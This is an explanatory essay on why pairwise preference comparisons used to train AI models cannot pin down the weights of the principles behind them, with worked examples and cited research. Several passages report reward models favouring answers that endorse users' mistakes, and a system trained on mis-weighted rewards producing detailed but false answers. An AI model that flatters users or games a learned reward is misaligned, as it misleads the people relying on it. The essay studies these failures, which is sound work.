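# Why pairwise preference data do not fix the weights of the principles behind them

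## Inferring principles and weights from comparisons

Pairwise preference data are records of choices between two options. AI developers collect them in large numbers by having people, and sometimes AI models, read a prompt and two responses and mark the better one. The developers then train a system to produce more responses like the preferred ones. Researchers have tried to infer the principles behind these choices and a numerical weight for each, but the choices alone often do not determine the weights.

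For example, someone shares the business plan for a bakery and asks whether it is ready to show to a bank. Response A points out that the plan leaves out wages, and that with wages included the shop loses money every month. Response B praises the care that went into the plan and suggests polishing a few details. A is accurate and blunt, while B is kind and vague. The rater picks A.

The file now holds the prompt, the two responses and the letter A, but not the marker's reason for choosing A. Any of several reasons would have produced the same entry. She may care more about accuracy than about kindness. She may care about both and have thought the blunt answer was the kind one, since it might protect somebody's savings. She may have liked the shorter text, or she may always judge by accuracy first and consider tone only to break a tie.

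Such an entry is a *comparison*, a record that a judge preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. The *judge* is the person or AI model whose choices we want to explain. A *principle* is a consideration that can favour one response over another, such as accuracy or kindness. Each principle has a *vote* on each comparison, which is +1 if it favours the first response, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. In the bakery case, the vote is +1 for accuracy and −1 for kindness. A principle's *weight* measures how much its vote counts towards the choice, and a *combination rule* turns the votes into one choice. That rule could be a weighted sum, a strict order of priority, or a random draw of one principle whose vote alone determines the choice. A *constitution* is a list of principles in ordinary language. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) borrowed the word from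 a training method and, in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, applied it to lists that a language model extracts from existing comparisons.

### The additive model

The usual starting point is the weighted sum. Under it, the probability that the judge chooses A is

P(A) = s(b × Σ w_k d_k)

where d_k is the vote of principle k, w_k is its weight, and b is a positive number for the judge's consistency. The function s is the logistic function, s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes one half, large positive numbers come out near 1 and large negative ones near 0.

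Suppose accuracy has weight 0.7, kindness has weight 0.3, and b is 2. The weighted votes in the bakery case add up to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Multiplying by b gives 0.8, and s(0.8) is about 0.69, so this judge picks the blunt answer about 69% of the time. A steadier judge with the same weights and a b of 5 picks it about 88% of the time.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, fitted this model to 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as whether one response was more truthful or less assertive than the other. They coded each label as −1, 0 or +1 and estimated one weight per feature. They included no separate b, so each weight corresponds to the product of b and w_k. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, against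 roughly 72% for a 52-billion-parameter neural network trained on the same data. That is good accuracy for a weighted sum of 23 labels, but a model can predict choices well with the wrong weights.

Most training pipelines skip the principles and use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar call it the predominant approach in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). The model gives each response a single score r, and the probability of choosing A over B is s(r_A − r_B). If accuracy and kindness are qualities that a response either has or lacks, the two models are equivalent, and a response's score is b times the sum of the weights of the qualities it has. The blunt answer then scores 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, the kind one scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the difference of 0.8 gives 69% again.

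The additive model and the Bradley-Terry model can disagree when qualities vary by degree, because a vote records only which response has more of a quality. For example, three equally weighted principles might rank three responses in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three votes then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. The additive model therefore predicts a cycle of preferences, which no assignment of a single score to each response can produce. Pukdee and colleagues show that choice frequencies fit Bradley-Terry if and only if some process that draws the winning and losing responses independently of each other, given the prompt, would yield the same frequencies. When the data violate that condition, fitting still returns the scores of the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data.

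A third variant keeps the sum but replaces votes with amounts. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes it as the typical assumption behind preference training. Each response is represented as a long list of numerical features, and each feature has a weight. The paper explains that these weights are hard to infer because two options usually differ in many ways at once. In its example, a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that the choice had something to do with small classes rather than a liking for names that come early in the alphabet. The standard model lacks this common sense and treats both differences as equally plausible causes.

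### What the weights are for

Regressions of this general type can be used to audit preference data. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) ran one on seven feedback datasets, using features that a small neural network had picked out from the differences between paired responses. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two models, responses that refuse a request win 31 percentage points less often than those that do not, holding length constant. The Anthropic data show the opposite preference on safety, and responses that comply with violent or illegal requests win 14 points less often. A developer who pools the two datasets, which is common practice, may be training on contradictory signals without knowing it. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, safety on a standard benchmark rose by 37% and general performance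 did not fall.

Inferred weights can also reveal biases that nobody intended. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's stated or implied beliefs was consistently among the most predictive of their 23 features, though not always the top one, and this became a standard explanation of why assistants flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined this explanation on three datasets, using a grader that also checks whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect differed between datasets, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A positive weight on "agrees with the user" may therefore partly reflect a preference for correct responses in cases where the user is right. The earlier regression did include truthfulness as a feature, but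 how well that separates the two preferences depends on how well GPT-4 could judge truth.

People also want to know how a system trades one value against another, such as how much kindness it would give up for a gain in accuracy. A wrong set of weights cannot tell them this, even if it predicts the system's choices well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes the same distinction for the related problem of inferring an agent's goals from its actions. Wrong goals are good enough for imitating the agent if they produce the right behaviour, but not for understanding its motives. Understanding requires *faithfulness*, the degree to which recovered principles describe what actually produced the choices.

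### A dataset, its labellers and a reward model

"What actually produced the choices" has more than one reading, because a project to recover weights can have any of three targets.

The comparisons most often come from an archived dataset. The weights inferred from it are the coefficients that best summarise the recorded choices, and they depend on which responses people saw. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those it expresses. If the two responses in every pair are equally secular or equally traditional, the dataset cannot show what its labellers thought about tradition, and researchers cannot ask a new question to find out. The dataset also cannot show what caused the choices. Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with choices and may not have driven them.

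The labellers are a different target, since weights for them would describe what influenced their choices. Findeis and colleagues warn against confusing the two targets, and their software prints a notice to that effect whenever it generates a constitution. There is some evidence that the two overlap. In one dataset, labellers had explained their choices, and a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features that Movva and colleagues had found in the same pairs. The explanation matched at least one of the four features present in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from those absent. About two in five explanations still matched none of the four features present, and people are not very good at reporting their own reasons.

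Pairwise comparisons may never capture some of what people care about. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who holds several priorities, some of which concern a whole pattern of decisions. For example, a person may want harm not to fall disproportionately on one group, and whether a given decision violates that priority depends on all the other decisions. Flanigan and Si prove that case-by-case comparisons cannot even reveal that the most extreme priorities of this type exist, including when the researcher suspects them beforehand.

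The remaining target is a *reward model*, sometimes called a preference model, which developers train to predict the choices and then use to score the responses of the system they are building. The weights it gives to principles can differ from those in its training data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten public reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. When scoring one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama group ranked words of achievement such as "success" higher than the Gemma group did, while the Gemma group favoured words of attachment such as "love". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The same difference appeared, and an audit of the data would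 not have revealed it.

A great advantage of studying a reward model is that a researcher can query it without limit. Christian and colleagues scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer. Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to build pairs for the preference model behind Claude 2. It scored an answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time, though a high figure is to be expected because they had selected the endorsing answers from thousands of drafts with the help of a related preference model. No archive allows an experiment like this. Human labellers fall in between. A researcher can ask them more questions while they are still available, but this costs money and they get tired.

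### What more data would and would not settle

Adding 10 to both scores in the bakery example gives the blunt answer 11.4 and the kind one 10.6. The difference is still 0.8, so the prediction is still 69%. Pukdee and colleagues note that the same holds for any constant and any pair of responses to the prompt. The two sets of scores are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they predict the same choice frequencies for every comparison of the kind collected.

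A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind fix it uniquely, under stated assumptions. The notion comes from econometrics. Under the definition by Dufour and Hsiao (2006), which applies to single quantities as well as whole models, a quantity is identifiable if all observationally equivalent explanations give it the same value. The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores is identifiable, but the level of the scores is not. Similarly, some facts about a judge's weights can be identifiable even when the weights themselves are not.

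The *identified set* consists of all the weightings compatible with unlimited data of a given kind. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls it the sharp identification region, and *A general theory of identification* (2020) describes it as the values that are consistent with the data and the assumptions. The weights are identifiable when the set has exactly one member.

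A large identified set is easily confused with a small sample. Suppose a researcher knows that b is 2, assumes that only accuracy and kindness matter and that neither weight is negative, and collects only comparisons like the bakery one, where the two principles conflict. If the accurate answer is chosen in 69 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 60% to 78%. In the model, this corresponds to an interval of 0.4 to 1.3 for b times the difference between the weights. After 10,000 comparisons at the same rate, the interval for that product narrows to 0.76 to 0.84. With enough data it closes in on 0.8, so the difference between the weights must be 0.4.

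The weights themselves are still undetermined. A judge could give accuracy a weight of 0.4 and kindness 0, or 0.7 and 0.3, or 2.4 and 2.0. The first judge is indifferent to kindness and the third cares about it a great deal, yet all three would choose each answer with the same frequency on every comparison in the file. More bakery comparisons would not distinguish these judges, but comparisons between equally accurate answers that differ in kindness would. The first judge would pick the kinder answer 50% of the time, the second 65% and the third 98%.

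The researcher could instead add an assumption, such as that the weights sum to 1. This leaves only 0.7 and 0.3, which look as precise as any other estimate, although the precision comes from the assumption rather than the data. Molinari recommends first finding out what the data allow with as few assumptions as possible, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how far each shrinks the set of possible values. Researchers have begun to do this for preference data. For example, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous two-way choices fix the overall direction of preference on a question but leave a region of possible values for how much lasting disagreement lies behind it.

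In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty can look alike. Sharma and colleagues used one feature for matching beliefs that the user states and another for matching beliefs that the user only implies. The estimates of the two weights tended to move in opposite directions, so the researchers judged them possibly unreliable and reported the combined effect. If the two features sometimes favor different responses, a larger sample of the same kind would eventually distinguish their weights, but if they never do, no such sample would, regardless of the size of the reported error bars.

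## Many weights under one additive rule

Several weightings can fit the choices perfectly, as they did in the bakery example, even if the additive model is exactly true, the researcher has the right list of principles, every vote is correct and the data are unlimited.

### Scale and units

The input to the logistic function is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. In the additive model it equals b × Σ w_k d_k, so b and the weights appear only as the products b × w_k.

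A judge with a weight of 2 on accuracy, a weight of 1 on kindness and a consistency b of 1 has log-odds of 1 × (2 − 1) = 1 in the bakery comparison, and picks the blunt answer 73% of the time. A judge with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a b of 2 has log-odds of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and also picks it 73% of the time. The two judges have the same choice probabilities in every other comparison as well, because multiplying b by the weights gives 2 and 1 for both. Comparisons can fix those products and the ratio between the weights, but not b or the weights themselves.

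Researchers usually get round this with a convention, such as setting b to 1, as Sharma and colleagues in effect did. It is then risky to compare weights between raters. Suppose one rater has weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, and another has 1 and 0.5. The second rater may care half as much about both principles, or may care just as much but pay less attention. We can say only that both raters count accuracy twice as heavily as kindness.

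Comparisons between datasets have the same problem, and an incomplete list of principles makes it worse. For example, a judge's product may be 2 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, while the researcher's list omits brevity. In one dataset, the paired responses are always equally long, so the more accurate one wins 88% of the time and the fitted weight on accuracy is 2. In another, the more accurate response is shorter in half of the pairs and longer in the rest. It wins 98% of the time when it is shorter and 50% when it is longer, or 74% overall, so the fitted weight drops to about 1.05 even though the judge is the same.

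Making the weights sum to 1 removes b from the comparison, but each weight then depends on what else is on the list. If accuracy has a weight of 2 and the only other principle has a weight of 1, accuracy's share is 0.67. Adding a third principle with a weight of 1 lowers that share to 0.5.

Units cause a similar problem when principles have scores instead of votes. If each extra word adds 0.002 to the log-odds, the weight on length is 0.002 per word or 0.2 per hundred words. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, discussed predicting graduate students' success from test scores and college grades. Viable applicants had test scores between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0, and he called it nonsensical to weight the two numbers without first standardising them (dividing each by its typical spread).

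Standardising gives the principles a common unit, but that unit depends on the dataset. If the typical difference in length is 50 words in one dataset and 200 in another, the same judge gets a standardised weight of 0.1 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Votes have the same problem to a lesser degree. A vote of +1 for accuracy might stand for a corrected date in one dataset and a corrected drug dose in another, and the fitted weight would change accordingly.

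### Principles that vote together

From here on, set b to 1, so that "weight" means the product. The next question is when comparisons determine even the products.

Write the votes as a table with one row per comparison and one column per principle. With unlimited data the researcher knows the log-odds for every row, which gives one equation per comparison:

d_i1 w_1 + d_i2 w_2 + … + d_iK w_K = log-odds of comparison i

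Now suppose a rival weighting w′ satisfies the same equations. Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives

d_i1 (w_1 − w′_1) + … + d_iK (w_K − w′_K) = 0

for every row. A rival therefore exists exactly when it is possible to change the weights in a way that cancels out in every comparison. Linear algebra supplies the test. The *rank* of a table is the largest number of its rows of which none can be built by adding, subtracting and rescaling the others. If the rank equals the number of principles, the only change that cancels everywhere is no change, and the weights are identifiable. If the rank is lower, infinitely many weightings fit.

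So K principles need at least K comparisons with independent vote patterns. Repeating a pattern does not raise the rank, and neither does swapping the two responses, which only flips every sign. Equivalently, the weights are identifiable if and only if no principle's column of votes is a weighted sum of the other principles' columns.

Here is a case that fails the test. The principles are accuracy, detail and kindness, and the file contains three patterns of votes. Pattern (1, 1, 0) has log-odds of 1.5, pattern (0, 0, 1) has 0.5, and pattern (1, 1, −1) has 1.0. Accuracy and detail always have the same vote, as they might if the better-informed answers were also the longer ones. The rank is 2, because (1, 1, −1) is (1, 1, 0) minus (0, 0, 1). The table below gives the predictions of three weightings.

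| Weights on accuracy, detail, kindness | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | Unseen pair (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0, 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| 0, 1.5, 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 73% | 18% |
| 3, −1.5, 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 73% | 99% |

One of these judges cares about accuracy and ignores detail, another cares about detail and ignores accuracy, and the third prizes accuracy and dislikes detail. They make the same choice on every pair in the file, but they would disagree on a pair it does not contain, in which a short accurate answer competes with a detailed but less accurate one.

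The identified set is a line on which accuracy has any weight t, detail has 1.5 − t, and kindness has 0.5. The data fix the weight on kindness and the sum of the other two. More generally, they fix the prediction for any pattern that can be built from the observed ones. For example, (1, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 0) plus (0, 0, 1), so its log-odds must be 2.0 and every weighting on the line predicts 88%. The pattern (1, −1, 0) cannot be built this way, and finding t would take a comparison of that kind. If no weight can be negative, t must lie between 0 and 1.5, which still allows any prediction from 18% to 82% for (1, −1, 0).

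The comparison with votes (1, 1, −1) tests the additive model, which requires log-odds of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. Any other value would have refuted the model. Passing this test supports the additive rule but does not narrow down the weights at all, so a model can easily fit well while its weights remain undetermined. Software may also hide the problem. A fitting routine that favors small weights would report 0.75 for accuracy and 0.75 for detail, but that even split would come from the routine rather than from the judge.

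### Choices without noise

Perfect consistency in a judge removes information. If a judge always picks the response with the higher weighted sum, the choices show which sum is higher but not by how much.

Suppose three principles each vote +1 or −1 on every comparison, giving eight possible patterns. One judge weights them 49, 49 and 2, and another weights them 1, 1 and 1. For the first judge, the two heavy principles outvote the light one when they agree and cancel out when they disagree, so that the light one decides. The first judge therefore always sides with the majority of principles, as the second does, and the two make the same choice in all eight cases.

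The same holds for any positive weights in which each principle has less than half of the total. If one principle has more than half, the judge follows that principle. Leaving exact ties aside, even unlimited data of this kind can sort judges with positive weights into only four groups, one that follows the majority and three that each follow a different single principle. Two judges can be in the same group even if one gives a principle 2% of the total weight and the other gives it 33%.

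The two judges can differ when a principle is silent. With votes of (1, 0, −1), the first judge's weighted sum is 49 − 2 = 47, so that judge always picks the first response. The second judge's sum is 1 − 1 = 0, a tie. But some weightings produce the same choices on every pattern of votes, even when principles are silent. Weights of 5, 4 and 2 are equivalent to weights of 6, 5 and 3 in this way, because both rank the principles in the same order and in both any two principles together outweigh the third.

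Noise can make it easy to tell the two judges apart from their choices on the same eight patterns, which was impossible without it. If the first judge has a b of 0.02 and the second a b of 2/3, both pick a unanimously favoured response 88% of the time. When the first judge's two heavy principles disagree, the first judge picks the response that most principles favour 51% of the time, and the second picks it 66% of the time.

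Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a general version of this point. They study a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step an agent can take, and a person who compares stretches of behaviour by their total reward. If the person's errors follow the logistic formula with a known consistency, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. If the person makes no errors, the comparisons never determine the scale of the rewards, and in some environments they determine only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero.

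This extra information depends on the form of the errors, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Logistic errors become more frequent as the two options get closer in value, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Suppose instead that our two judges pick the wrong response by accident 10% of the time, whatever the gap. Both then side with the majority in 90% of choices on each of the eight patterns, so their choices again fail to distinguish their weights. Fitting a logistic model to a real judge assumes that the judge's errors follow the logistic pattern. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data simulated under the standard assumptions.

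Recovering a subject's ranking of options from choices requires weaker assumptions than recovering the numerical scores behind it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, considered an experimenter who offers a subject one pair of alternatives after another, such as bundles of goods in varying amounts. They gave conditions under which any ranking that fits the choices converges on the subject's true ranking. One condition is that the subject respects some agreed order, for example by preferring more of each good to less. For numerical scores, they showed only that certain carefully selected estimates converge. The 2020 version, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, allows for mistakes. Its method can recover the ranking even if the experimenter doesn't know how likely each mistake is, as long as the subject picks the better alternative more than half of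 the time and the preferences and the pairs offered meet certain conditions. There is no such general guarantee for the size of the gaps between alternatives, and an estimate of weights gets much of its information from those gaps when principles contribute only votes.

### Different weights, similar predictions

Exact failures of the rank condition are probably rare in large datasets, since a few comparisons will usually break the pattern. But suppose that accuracy and detail favor the same response in 99% of comparisons and opposite responses in 1%, that kindness never favors either response, and that the judge's true weights are 1.5 on accuracy and 0 on detail. A model with the true weights predicts the judge's choice 81.8% of the time. A model with the weights swapped puts all its weight on detail, which the judge ignores, yet it predicts the choice 81.1% of the time, less than one percentage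 point worse.

The weights here are identifiable, so with enough data the researcher will find them. In a file of 10,000 comparisons, about 100 are conflicts. The accurate response wins about 82 of these, while the swapped model predicts that it wins 18. A file of 300 comparisons has about three conflicts, too few to be sure which model is right. In either file, using the swapped model barely lowers overall predictive accuracy.

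Psychologists and statisticians encountered this problem decades ago and called it the *flat maximum*, meaning that near the best solution, large changes in the settings make little difference to the result. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) wrote about experiments that pay participants for correct responses so that researchers can infer what they perceived from how they respond. They showed that a participant can respond quite differently from the ideal and lose hardly any money, and remarked that researchers had already rediscovered the flat maximum, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

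*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) makes the corresponding argument for weights. It assumes uncorrelated, standardised predictors whose true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and calculates how much less of the variation in the outcome the model explains when every weight is replaced with 0.5. Wainer put the expected loss at 1/96 per predictor, but his calculation omits the density of the distribution. The correct figure is 1/48, which is still small. With two predictors, the true weights explain about 54% of the variation on average and equal weights explain about 50%. Equal weights can even do better on new data, because they are not fitted to chance patterns in one sample. Wainer concluded that unequal weights are rarely necessary for someone interested "solely in prediction", provided that each predictor points in the right direction and the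 predictors correlate positively with each other.

Dawes described an experiment that bears more directly on judges. Psychologists had fitted weighted sums to experts' judgements and found that the sums usually predicted the real outcome better than the experts did. Several of them, including Dawes, thought this happened because the fitted weights captured the expert's underlying policy without the day-to-day noise. To test this idea, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan built 10,000 models for each of five prediction tasks, giving each weight a sensible sign but a random size.

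In one task, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of other students. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Models fitted to their judgements reached 0.50, models with random weights 0.51 and models with equal weights 0.60. For psychiatric diagnoses, the fitted models scored 0.31 and the random ones 0.30. For later ratings by university staff, the fitted models scored 0.25 and the random ones 0.39. The fitted models did clearly better only in an artificial task about the value of ellipses, where they scored 0.89 and the random ones 0.84. Their success was therefore poor evidence that their weights captured anything special about the experts. Random weights would be a useful control for anyone who now cites predictive success as support for a set of recovered weights.

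How much the flat maximum matters depends on what the model is for. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues against treating it as a "curse of insensitivity". If competing models predict about equally well, a developer can choose the one cheapest to build and easiest to use. That is good advice for prediction, but not for describing the judge faithfully.

The flatness also depends on which options people compare. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, as Dawes noted. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, the two sums are almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.98. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, pointed out that in real decisions the options' good qualities tend to correlate negatively. Nobody needs a decision aid to choose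 an option that is better in every way, and once people have discarded the options that are worse on all counts, the rest involve trade-offs.

McClelland calculated how well equal weights reproduce evaluations whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. When the attributes are uncorrelated, the equal-weight evaluations correlate at 0.89 with the true ones. When the attributes correlate at −0.93, which he considered typical of a moderate trade-off, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variation in the true evaluations. At that correlation, once the larger true weight exceeds 0.58, ignoring the other attribute altogether works better than weighting the two equally.

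The same is true of preference data. If one response is both more accurate and kinder, every positive weighting predicts that the judge will choose it, so a dataset of such pairs gives high predictive accuracy but little information about the weights. The bakery comparison is more informative because its two principles conflict. A model's average predictive score over both types of pair can be excellent because of the easy pairs, even if the model makes serious mistakes on the pairs where the principles conflict.

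### When an undetermined weight is harmless

Whether any of this matters depends on what someone wants to do with the weights. Skalse and colleagues give an exact criterion. Let f(R) stand for the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) for whatever a user wants to compute from it. Learning from the data can lead to any reward function that produces the same data as the true one. The use *tolerates the ambiguity* of the data if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

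f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Here, an undetermined weight is "harmless" for a given purpose if every weighting in the identified set gives the same result.

For many purposes, the scale of the weights doesn't matter. Doubling all the weights doubles every response's score, so the best of ten candidate responses is still the best. Scale does matter in some training methods, which reward a system for varied behaviour as well as for high scores. If the bonus for variety stays the same, doubling the scores makes the bonus matter less, and the system behaves differently.

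A researcher can use any of the three weightings for the file on accuracy, detail and kindness to predict the judge's choices on more pairs of the same sort. Any of them also gives the weight on kindness, which is 0.5 in all three. But an auditor cannot learn from the file whether the judge values accuracy, because the weight on accuracy might be 0, 1.5 or 3.

Noiseless choices show the order in which a judge ranks options but not the size of the gaps between them, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a judge prefers an excellent draft to a mediocre one, and a mediocre one to a useless one. The scores could be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. A system that can pick the best draft does not need to know which. But suppose it must choose between a draft that is certain to be mediocre and an attempt that is equally likely to be excellent or useless. The attempt is worth 5 on average,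 so the system should choose the mediocre draft under the first set of scores and the attempt under the second. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the other data sources they examine leave only ambiguity that is harmless for finding the best behaviour in a fixed environment, but that noiseless comparisons are an exception when actions have uncertain outcomes.

An ambiguity can also become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a developer adopts the weights 0, 1.5 and 0.5 because they fit the file perfectly, and trains a system to produce responses that score well. Detailed answers in the file were also accurate, but the new system can earn the same score with detailed answers that are false, because the weights don't penalize inaccuracy. Training can therefore produce the kind of pairs on which the rival weightings disagree.

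Skalse and colleagues study rewards that researchers learn by observing an agent's behaviour. They prove that wherever the odds of an action's outcomes differ between the old environment and a new one, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can imply any average reward in the new one. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, and the data reveal only that its average reward is 1. The two rewards could be 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. In a new environment where the first outcome occurs 90% of the time, the average is 1 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. Comparisons with logistic errors and known consistency avoid this result if they cover every possible stretch of behaviour, since they fix the reward of each outcome separately. They still don't determine the reward of anything that can happen only in the new environment.

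## Different ways of combining the same principles

All the rival judges so far added up weighted votes. A judge could combine the votes of the same principles differently, and a file of comparisons does not record the method. A constitution usually doesn't specify how to combine its principles either, such as how to trade off accuracy and kindness, and AI models that apply the same list can reach different verdicts.

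### Four combination rules

The additive model combines the principles with a *weighted sum*. Psychologists call this kind of rule *compensatory*, because high scores on some principles can make up for a low score on another.

Under a *strict priority order*, the judge applies the first principle and moves on to the second only if the first favors neither answer. A judge who puts accuracy first always picks the blunt answer in the bakery case, and kindness matters only when two answers are equally accurate. The principles have ranks rather than weights, but weights can sometimes reproduce the ranking. Suppose three principles each indicate only which answer is better, if either, and not by how much. If the judge never errs, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the order exactly, and so do weights of 100, 10 and 1, because in both sets each weight exceeds the sum of those below it.

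Weights are harder to use to imitate a strict priority order when answers can satisfy principles to different degrees. If answers can differ in accuracy by as little as 0.01 and in kindness by as much as 1, accuracy needs more than 100 times the weight of kindness. Flanigan and Si note that steep weights approximate a priority order only if the differences that count have some minimum size. The two rules can also produce different patterns of error. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a b of 1 and logistic errors, a judge sides with the first principle against the other two 73% of the time, and with all three when they agree 99.9% of the time. A judge who follows a strict order but slips in 5% of all comparisons would side with the first principle 95% of the time in both cases.

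Under a *random draw*, the judge picks one principle at random for each comparison and decides by that principle alone. A principle's weight is the probability that the judge draws it. In the simplest version, the judge flips a coin if the drawn principle favors neither option.

Finally, a rule can have *exceptions or interactions*, so that a principle's contribution depends on the prompt or on the other qualities of the responses. A judge might put accuracy first except when the user is grieving, or might value kindness only in accurate answers. Philosophers have discussed interactions since at least 1903, when G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use separately.

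Psychologists have not settled which rule people use. Flanigan and Si review work in which people make coherent compromises between moral values, and other work in which people refuse to compromise on certain values at all.

### One set of choices, three explanations

Suppose a judge compares answers on accuracy and kindness, and both principles count in every comparison. When the principles conflict, the judge picks the more accurate answer 70% of the time. When they agree, the judge picks the answer that is better on both 95% of the time.

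A weighted sum fits these figures exactly. With b set to 1, the weights must add up to 2.94, the log-odds of 95%, and differ by 0.85, the log-odds of 70%. Accuracy therefore has a weight of 1.90 and kindness 1.05.

A judge who draws one of the two principles at random for each comparison also fits these figures exactly. When the principles agree, either draw favors the same answer, so a 95% rate means the judge picks the wrong answer by accident 5% of the time. When they conflict, the judge picks the accurate answer either by drawing accuracy and applying it correctly or by drawing kindness and making a mistake. If p is the probability of drawing accuracy, then 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.70, so p is about 0.72.

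A priority order with an exception also fits the data. The judge might put accuracy first in 72% of prompts and kindness first in the other 28%, again with a 5% error rate. Each of these rules has two adjustable numbers, and there are only two frequencies to fit, so a perfect fit is no evidence for any of them. A plain priority order with a constant error rate has only one adjustable number and does not fit, because it predicts the same percentage whether the principles conflict or agree.

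The three explanations differ when one of the principles is silent.

| Rule | Both agree | They conflict | Only accuracy votes | Only kindness votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 95% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Random draw | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Priority order with exception | 95% | 70% | 95% | 95% |

The random draw does badly here because the judge flips a coin whenever the principle it draws favors neither answer. When only kindness favors an answer, the judge draws kindness 28% of the time and picks the kinder answer in 95% of those cases. The other 72% of the time it draws accuracy, flips a coin, and picks the kinder answer half the time. Overall, it picks the kinder answer 62.5% of the time.

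Separating the draw from the weighted sum by two standard errors would take about 70 comparisons in which only kindness favors one response, or about 300 in which only accuracy does. The result also depends on what the judge does when the first principle drawn favors neither response. A judge who then draws again would score 95% in both columns, just like the judge with the exception. To tell those two judges apart, a researcher would have to sort the conflicts by type of prompt and check whether the judge always puts kindness first for some types.

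"The weight of accuracy" means something different under each rule. Accuracy has 64% of the total weight in the sum and a 72% chance of being selected in the draw. Under the third rule, it has no general weight but ranks first in 72% of prompts. Changing the mix of prompts would change that percentage even if the judge stayed the same.

The weighted sum and the draw are more closely related than they look. If e is the error rate and p_k is the probability of drawing principle k, the probability that a judge who draws picks the first response is

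P = ½ + (½ − e) × Σ p_k d_k

This model is also a weighted sum of votes, but it gives a probability, while the additive model gives log-odds. The rank test from the previous section therefore applies here too. The model also avoids the problem of scale, because draw probabilities add up to 1 by definition. In the example, the data give 0.325 for accuracy and 0.125 for kindness. Their sum, 0.45, implies an error rate of 5%, and their ratio gives draw probabilities of 72% for accuracy and 28% for kindness.

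With more principles, the two rules can make different predictions even when every principle votes. Suppose three equally important principles always vote and the judge follows a unanimous vote 95% of the time. In a two-to-one split, the weighted sum predicts that the judge sides with the majority 73% of the time, while the draw predicts 65%.

### The random draw in Constitutional AI

At least one well-known training method draws its principles at random. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. The assistant wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts. A second language model, the feedback model, then received the conversation, both responses and one principle, which the researchers had picked at random from a set of 16. One of these principles was to choose the response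 that is less harmful and that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

The feedback model assigned each response a probability, such as 80% for A and 20% for B. The researchers used these probabilities as labels, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a preference model on both. They found, without measuring it formally, that drawing from 16 principles made the preference model notably more robust than using the same principle for every label.

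The paper assigns no numerical weights to the principles. If each was equally likely to come up, each had a nominal weight of 1/16, or about 6%. The real influence of a consideration could be quite different.

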